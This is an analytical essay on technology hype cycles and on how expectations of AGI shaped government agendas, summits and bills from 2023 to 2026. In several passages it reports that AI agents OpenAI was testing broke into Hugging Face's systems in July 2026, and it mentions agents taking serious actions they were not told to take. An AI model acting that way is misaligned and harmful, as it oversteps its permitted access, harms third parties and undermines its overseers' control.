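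Neural networks are a harder case for Gartner's model. If their history from the perceptron to AlexNet is a single cycle, it took 54 years, when even a slow technology should need no more than about 20. If it is a series of cycles, the early ones never reached a plateau. Linden and Fenn could call neural networks a phoenix, but nobody can recognise a phoenix until it comes back, and in 1975 neural networks looked just like an extinct technology. In Gartner's account, a technology recovers as customers gradually learn how to use it, but neural networks had few customers and recovered when researchers had enough data and computing power to train larger ones.

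The sociologists can explain the decline of neural networks in the late 1960s more easily than their revival. The decline fits one of Konrad's causes of collapse, because Rosenblatt's research lost its protection after attacks from Minsky and Papert, who were committed to a competing technology. The revival is harder to explain because the large promises and investments came after AlexNet's success in 2012.

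In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) suggests why some technologies get a second chance. Drawing partly on later work by van Lente and two colleagues, he argues that a technology with many vaguely defined uses can recover from disappointment because its backers can attach new hopes to it, whereas one with a single narrow use cannot recover this way. The perceptron and the Lisp machine fit this argument. No perceptron became the walking, talking machine that the Navy expected, but its descendants could read cheques, while the Lisp machine was built for one purpose and never returned. Machine translation is a counterexample, because it had one clearly defined use and lost most of its American funding after 1966, yet came back when IBM's researchers tried statistical methods in the late 1980s.

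### What would count against the theories

The main objection to the hype cycle is that people see it in the few cases they happen to remember. Expert systems stand out because they crashed and neural networks because they came back, but hardly anyone talks about text messaging, which spread without much fuss. Gerard traces Gartner's graph to a magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admitted he had not quantified his observation.

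The best reply is a weaker claim, that people tend to expect too much of a new technology early on, whatever happens to it later. Linden and Fenn say that most technologies follow the pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Some of the evidence does not depend on famous cases. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they followed. Gartner may also have predicted the dot-com crash in its 1999 chart for e-business, according to a claim repeated in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. But three biofuels in one small country are a narrow sample, and one correct forecast is weak evidence without a count of the incorrect ones.

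Even many correct forecasts that attention will fall after a peak could mislead, because it would usually fall even if nobody had been disappointed. If analysts pick the technologies that get the most attention in a given year, most of those will get less attention later, just as the winner of one golf tournament usually finishes lower in the next. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

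A fair test would need a list of technologies, a measure and a deadline, all fixed in advance. Gartner might predict, for example, that 60 per cent of the technologies it places at the peak in 2027 will lose half their press coverage within five years, and that half of those will regain it within ten. The model would fail if coverage of the peak technologies fell no more often than coverage of equally prominent technologies placed elsewhere on the curve, or if it fell but rarely recovered. Gartner would also have to name any exceptions, including phoenixes, at the start.

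Because the vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle chart has no fixed measure, its placement of generative AI can be read in two ways. In June 2024 Gartner said that the technology had passed the peak, although investment in AI had reached a new high, as 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment* reported. Gartner (2026) described AI investment as still strong but the value that companies got from it as uneven. The slump that should follow the peak had not appeared in investment, but the placement may have been right if judged by customers' satisfaction.

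If the sociologists are right that failure damages credibility, funders should cut a programme more sharply when it misses a target that anyone can check than when it makes equally little progress towards a vague one. DARPA's decisions in the 1970s fit this prediction, since it ended the speech programme over a disputed target but kept most of its support for AI at three universities. A larger comparison might show no such difference, which would count against the theory. To test the certainty trough, a researcher could ask builders, managers and outside critics of the same AI system to forecast its performance anonymously, with a range for each answer. If the managers' ranges were no narrower than the others', MacKenzie's pattern would not hold for that system.

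## How expectations of AGI reach government agendas

The theories of hype concern people who buy a technology or pay for research on it. Most legislators and ministers do neither, and AI competes for their time with wars, budgets and hospitals. In political science, the agenda is the set of subjects that officials take seriously at a given time. Three well-known accounts of how subjects reach the agenda lead to different predictions about what governments do when expectations of AGI rise or fall.

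### Three accounts of official attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, specialists worry about a problem but the public hardly notices it. A dramatic event then causes both alarm and confidence that the country can fix the problem. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as some people lose heart and others get bored. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than at the start, and the agencies created during the excitement carry on.

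If Downs is right, rising expectations of AGI should bring sudden alarm, promises of action and new public bodies. Attention should fade when AGI is late or when politicians see what controls would cost, but the new bodies should survive. Downs was describing problems that seriously harm only a minority, that powerful groups would lose money by solving, and that make dull news. AGI meets the first two conditions, since it has not yet harmed anyone and strict controls would cost rich companies a lot. It doesn't meet the third, because a machine that might destroy humanity makes interesting news, so attention may last longer than in his cycle.

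*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) draws on interviews with American officials, congressional staff and lobbyists. Kingdon found three streams in policymaking that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains conditions that people think the government should address. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists often write years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A new law becomes likely when all three come together, usually because somebody with a ready-made proposal notices the chance. Kingdon called these brief opportunities policy windows.

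In Kingdon's framework, rising expectations of AGI mainly affect the problem stream. They should lead to speeches and hearings, but to laws only where a proposal is ready and the people in power are willing to act. When expectations fall, the policy window closes, and sponsors keep their proposals for the next one.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In quiet times, a small group of agencies, specialists and companies controls a subject and defends a shared image of it. Critics win when they spread a different image and take the subject to other committees, courts or levels of government. In the 1950s, American nuclear power had an image of cheap, modern electricity. Once critics made it a question of safety, many more officials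 claimed a say in it. On this view, expectations of AGI should have little effect on policy until they displace the image of AI as an ordinary industry. Then many public bodies should act quickly. Later disappointment should not restore the old arrangement, because the newly involved bodies keep their powers.

### What the counts measure

The usual measures of policy attention have risen a lot since 2022. Most of the figures below come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The figures on mentions in legislatures come from HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and those on state bills come from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The figures on speeches come from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments.

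| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 | The 2026 edition does not continue the series |
| Share of parliamentary speeches that concern AI | 1.06% in 2023 | 1.70% in 2026 | Covers every aspect of AI |
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 | Counts people, not hearings |
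| State bills on AI in the private sector | 86 in 2023 | 589 in 2025 | Includes bills that failed |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 | Leaves out laws that do not use the phrase "artificial intelligence" |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 in 2016 | 58 in 2025 | Includes orders that remove earlier rules |

None of these series counts AGI separately, and much of what they count has little to do with it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, all titled "Oversight of AI", including one on the future of journalism and one on election deepfakes. The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT came out, but that may reflect the product's use by millions of people as well as the expectations of AGI it raised.

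*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from before the summer of 2026, comes closest to counting the members of Congress who take AGI seriously. It used one language model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. About 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial statement on AI from 151. The post names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. By its descriptions, seven of these 21 worried mainly about losing a race with China. The post calls the scores noisy, and they measure public statements, which may differ from how members vote.

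The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its ordinary name for advanced AI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An official who uses the term may not expect machines smarter than people, so counts of the word "superintelligence" in official documents from late 2026 are harder to interpret.

Budgets are a stricter measure of policy attention because funding one programme leaves less money for others. Britain gave its first team for testing advanced models £100 million in 2023, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024. That $10 million was less than 0.2 per cent of the amount the US government spent on AI grants and contracts that year, which Stanford HAI puts at about $5.9 billion.

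### 2023: open letters and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

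No leading laboratory paused, but governments reacted within months. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley Park that November. In a speech the week before, he said that humanity could lose control of a "super intelligence", though he considered this unlikely. The speech is unusually direct evidence that expectations of AGI influenced a head of government. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs.

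The European Union got a more durable result than the United States because it already had a bill. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough stand-in for capability. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so the American response depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel. This difference supports Kingdon's account, in which the same alarm leads to a law only where a proposal is ready.

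### 2025: the Paris summit and GPT-5

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and replaced it with one aimed at American dominance in AI. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government said the text was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

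Expectations of AGI had not fallen before the Paris summit. Just after it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027. What had changed was that a new president wanted fewer rules. Downs's cycle does not explain this well, because in his account attention fades when people grow tired of a problem or discover its costs. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had changed while the problem stream stayed much the same.

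Some members of Congress were becoming more worried in the same months. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that at a House hearing on China and AI in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was writing an "AGI Safety Act", and Jill Tokuda described artificial superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats. They were speaking on a committee set up to deal with the Chinese Communist Party, so they raised AGI in the context of rivalry with China.

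OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared it to an expert with a doctorate, and many people expected it to be as big an advance as GPT-4. Users quickly posted examples of its simple mistakes, and OpenAI brought back an older model within days after many complained about losing it. Two days after the release, David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer" forecasts of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong, because rival models were clustering at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had effectively disproved it.

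The disappointment came too late to have caused the administration's policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order seven months earlier, and the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which emphasized innovation and infrastructure, on 23 July. Sacks and Krishnan used GPT-5 to defend a choice the government had already made. GPT-5 probably made that choice easier to defend, but this is hard to test.

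The release of GPT-5 did not noticeably slow officials who wanted more control over AI. About eight weeks later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory government tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's justification for the tests was that AI was approaching human-level performance "in virtually all domains". That same week, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents.

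Congress also ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. CongressDocket summarises a Senate bill for a committee to study the path to AGI, which the bill defines as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee would have to plan how the armed forces could adopt AGI and how they could counter an enemy that had it. Congress put a similar committee into the annual defence act in December 2025. In MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, though, the law firm Morrison Foerster expected Congress to investigate chip exports, data centres, child safety and jobs in 2026, and its list does not mention AGI.

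### 2026: fears before the incidents

Fear of very powerful AI was growing in Congress before anything went badly wrong. Sanders told the Senate on 25 February that the world was at the beginning of its most profound technological revolution (Congressional Record, 2026). *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), a republished news report, describes an April roundtable at which members of a House subcommittee began with worries about leaked government data and fake pornography and ended up discussing "destruction". On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft law that included safety rules for the largest models.

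In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Three days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act. On the same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down their systems.

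Obernolte and Trahan drafted their safety rules five weeks before the attack, so it cannot explain why they wrote them, though it may explain the timing. Kingdon described a similar pattern, in which a finished proposal waits for an event. The attack did prompt other bills. When Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, they cited the Hugging Face cyberattack as an example of what AI could launch without anyone noticing, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

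In addition to the incidents, there were warnings from inside the industry. In July employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the debate moved from cybersecurity in August to loss of human control in September.

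### The response in Washington

On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Fifteen days later he signed an accord on the safety of advanced models with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, so they can't be sued for breaking these promises. The Associated Press (2026) headlined its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

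Between the two events, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The United States called them a "super intelligence" dialogue (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese government's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the same month, twenty other governments and the European Union adopted a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and China published the third version of its AI safety framework (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

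Congress passed no AI bills. Republican senators blocked attempts to hurry two safety bills through, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of Obernolte and Trahan's package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

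In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. Federal agencies then published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes serious actions it was not told to take. Sources differ on whether companies now have to report such incidents. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from an Australian research institute, describes a new requirement to disclose them immediately, while Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin describes a call on companies to do so. Both cite Axios, and neither mentions a law that requires disclosure, so the second description is probably closer to the legal position.

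The institutes founded in 2023 have survived under new names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Downs, like Baumgartner and Jones, would expect such bodies to outlast the alarm that created them. But survival does not guarantee influence. ASPI, citing unnamed sources in The Telegraph, reports that the US government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in September to stop sharing new models with the British institute and restored access only in October.

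The elections of 3 November changed the politics more than anything since Trump's return. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

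The intelligence services, consumer regulators, a new caucus and the states have taken up the subject, which looks like the start of a burst in Baumgartner and Jones's sense. But federal policy has not yet moved much. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models, and he can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Kingdon's account fits the situation at the end of 2026 better, because there is plenty of alarm and many proposals, but the president remains opposed.

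### AGI or something else

The security incidents are the strongest rival explanation for the activity of 2026. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A regulator could demand the same from any software company whose product had broken into other people's computers. Sanders, by contrast, told the Associated Press that he feared a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". His bill with Greg Casar would ban any system that surpasses human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

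The LessWrong list predates the attack on Hugging Face, so it offers a rough way to separate the two causes. It already included Sanders, Lieu and Moran as people who took AGI seriously, but not Gottheimer and Lawler, who cited the attack, or Obernolte and Trahan. The incidents therefore seem to have given worried members an opening and to have brought in others who had not publicly shared the worry. This evidence covers only a handful of people on a noisy list. The causes also interact, because people who expect superintelligence soon will see a break-in by AI agents as an early warning, where others may see a badly run test.

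Jobs account for much of the growth in attention outside the United States. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the share of AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 per cent in 2023 to 33.8 per cent in 2026. Multiplying these figures by AI's share of all speeches shows that speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of the total, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the increase in speeches about AI. Most politicians who proposed a response wanted to encourage adoption. Investment and support made up 55.2 per cent of the responses they mentioned, and regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent. Fear for jobs can come from an expectation of AGI, as when Sanders warned in 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. But legislators can also worry about call centres or translators without expecting AGI.

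Rivalry with China is the argument that American politicians of both parties share most widely. In early 2026 Republicans used it to support coal power, mineral refineries and data centres, while Democrats used it to attack Trump's export policy (Roll Call, *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties*, 2026). Like the alarm over Japan in the 1980s, the argument can persuade people whether or not they believe in thinking machines. The latest push for chip controls followed the release in November of licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. House leaders of both parties then backed new restrictions in the defence bill. The prospect of AGI makes the race seem more urgent to some members of Congress, but military and commercial rivalry would probably have led to export controls anyway.

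Lobbying on AI is harder to separate from expectations of AGI because some of the companies that predict AGI also lobby. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,448 lobbyists on AI for software and services companies in 2025, or 30 per cent of the total. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most AI lobbyists of any organisation, with 91, followed by Microsoft, Meta, Intuit and Amazon. Health, media and finance companies also lobbied on AI, and many of them presumably cared about rules for the software they already used. In congressional hearings, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 per cent in 2017 and 2018 to 37 per cent in the Congress that began in 2025.

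Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of AGI attract political attention and help the industry portray regulation as obsolete. His paper is theoretical and does not measure the effect. Events since 2023 support his claim about attention more than his claim about regulation, since Sunak and Sanders drew on the same expectations to argue for control. In October 2026 Anthropic, which expects very powerful AI and also warns of extreme risks, lobbied over the rules it would have to follow by circulating its own draft of a federal safety law. Under the draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Safety campaigners thought this was too weak.

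### Which laws would exist anyway

Laws depend on expectations of AGI much less than speeches do. The table compares some of the main laws by the harm they address. The verdicts in the last column are judgements based on when each law began and the reasons for it.

| Law | Harm it addresses | Would it exist without talk of AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Almost certainly |
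| Utah and California laws on chatbots (2025–2026) | Harm to users' mental health and privacy, especially children's | Almost certainly |
| No Robo Bosses Act (California, 2026) | Dismissal or discipline by software alone | Almost certainly |
| EU AI Act, rules on uses | Unsafe or unfair decisions in hiring, policing and similar areas | Yes, since the Commission proposed them in 2021 |
| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | Large-scale risks from the most capable systems | Probably, but in a weaker form |
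| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | Probably not in this form |
| Pentagon committee on AGI (US, 2025) | Military surprise by an enemy with AGI | No |

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists only one AI law as enacted by 3 August 2026, the Take It Down Act, which deals with a harm that deepfakes were already causing. The tracker is selective and leaves out provisions inside larger laws, such as the defence act.

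SB 53 is the most important American law that probably would not have passed without the expectation of much more powerful AI. Newsom had commissioned a report, published in June 2025, that warned of "irreversible harms" and of biological and nuclear misuse. He signed the law three months later. Current models could raise some of these fears on their own, so even SB 53 does not depend only on expectations of AGI. Anthropic's draft federal law would override SB 53. After the criticism in October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that part of the draft.

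## Whether claims about AGI help or harm policy

Most critics of AGI claims accept that such claims influence governments. They object that the claims draw officials' attention to the wrong problems, help the companies that want to build AGI, or make rival states hurry to build it. Defenders of the claims reply that governments need years to prepare and may run out of time if they wait for proof.

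### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). People who share this view point out that AI systems already reproduce social biases, and that people use them to make deepfake pornography and misinformation. They think speculation about future machines distracts from these harms, which suits the companies responsible for them.

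The worry that claims about AGI distract from other risks is older than ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books on superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. It said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

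Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

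Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. "Significant" means the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if all were false.

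| Rating | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the June effect was between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

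The survey experiments leave open whether talk of AGI changes institutions' agendas, research funding or regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A participant can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a legislature has limited time, so hours spent on superintelligence are not available for problems such as biased hiring software. Participants also read five headlines once, while legislators hear from lobbyists and advisers for years. The experiments do offer some evidence about voters. If voters stay worried about present harms, politicians still have a reason to act on them, which removes one way AGI talk could distract a legislature.

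The evidence on governments is indirect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of existential risk. Most recent AI laws also deal with present harms. But ChatGPT could have increased both kinds of attention, and nobody knows how many hearings on bias there would have been without the talk of extinction. A better test would be to follow individual committees and check whether those that took up superintelligence then spent less time on present harms than similar committees that did not.

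Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people should not care about both the present and long-term risks of AI, and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news would find it harder to handle a pandemic. If this is right, some work on present harms also reduces the long-term danger, though officials still have to decide which work to do first.

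### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves is more concerned with who benefits from AGI talk, and calls AGI a case of "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation in a future so vague that nobody can check them now. Ordinary hype tends to end when a product disappoints, but deep hype can survive disappointment because so much about AGI is uncertain, including what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive, how it would make money, and how it would affect government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Each of these uncertainties leaves room for new promises.

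In his account, the promises appeal to venture capitalists, who accept many losses for the chance of one enormous success and often back unprofitable companies. Their money pays for researchers and data centres, which make the promised future look closer and attract more money. Officials may then conclude that AGI will arrive whatever they do, and that they can only choose who builds it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

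This is a plausible account of the incentives. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold makes sense for investors but is a strange test of intelligence. He is less convincing when he argues that talk of AGI displaces other concerns. One of his three examples is concern about job losses, but the share of parliamentary speeches on AI that were about work nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026.

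Belsunces Gonçalves's theory is also hard to test because he counts both promises and warnings as hype. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This seems to contradict the theory, but he could reply that Wang was presenting himself as a responsible guardian of the future. It is unclear what an executive could say that would count against the theory.

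Even if executives have selfish motives, a government cannot tell from them whether AGI is close or what to do about it. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* argues that the case for regulation does not depend on executives' motives, because a few companies' internal policies should not be the only control on such a powerful technology.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on the arrival of superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but gradually, because organisations need time to build products and rearrange their work.

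In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that experts will soon agree about AGI. They do not think a compromise would work either, because some policies that help in one possible future do damage in another. If superintelligence is close, it may be sensible to let only a few companies have the strongest models, so that the government can watch them. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy gives those companies too much power and leaves everyone exposed to the same faults in their models. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many computers ran Windows.

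Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to settle the question with probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe has neither useful precedents nor a precise model. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its cause. They oppose most restrictions on who can build or use powerful AI, but they tell governments to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as the two of them expect.

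The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 won Narayanan and Kapoor some new supporters for their thesis that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned these supporters that they might not quite understand it. The thesis rests mainly on how slowly people adopt a technology, so one weak model does little to confirm it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will then overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Slow adoption would also give little protection against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone gave it power over important ones. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging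 Face in July 2026. The attack weakens that argument, though it strengthens the case for better computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

### Warnings before proof

The Institute for Law & AI also starts from uncertainty but puts more weight on AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its paper *Radical Optionality* assumes that such AI is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it in some way. It therefore argues that governments should build the capacity to act before they know exactly what they will need to do.

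Regulation can take years to take effect. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply about four years after the European Commission proposed the law. Forecasting cannot remove the uncertainty policymakers face in the meantime. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently take power from humanity, will be answered only when it is too late to use the answer.

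On its own, this argument could justify preparing for any imaginable disaster, so it needs some judgement about which disasters are likely enough to matter. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, in the Indian Express, partly avoids this problem. It questions numerical forecasts of extinction but still recommends making sure people can audit and stop AI systems, because a badly controlled system can do harm without destroying humanity.

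Some warnings come with a deadline. In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. A deadline may prompt legislators to act, but if it passes without a disaster, the next warning may be easier to dismiss.

### A race between states

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *Ahimsa against extinction* (Kumar, 2026) explains why such beliefs make it hard for the United States or China to slow down alone, since the other might surge ahead. A government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the world will see a six-month safety delay as a terrible risk. If it expects AI to resemble electricity, the delay matters much less, because success will depend mainly on how well a country uses the technology.

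Belsunces Gonçalves thinks talk of an "AGI arms race" has helped to justify huge projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that Trump endorsed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such talk has not clearly slowed regulation, and that American state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024. They add that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station harms the country that built it. This comparison works for accidents with civilian AI, but that part of their argument sets aside military AI and cyberattacks, where a race seems most likely.

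The effect on rivalry probably depends on what officials believe about AGI. They have a reason to hurry if they think it will obey whoever builds it first, but rivals have a shared reason to be careful if they think it may escape everyone's control. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI in the same month as Trump's speech, so a government can act on both beliefs at once.

### When a false alarm costs more than preparation saves

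Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI will cause a loss of 100, and that preparation costs 1 and would reduce that loss by a fifth. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody can supply real ones, but they show what the decision depends on. Preparation lowers the expected loss from 10 to 8, a net gain of 1 after its cost. If the other numbers stay the same, preparation is worthwhile as long as the chance of the loss is above 5 per cent.

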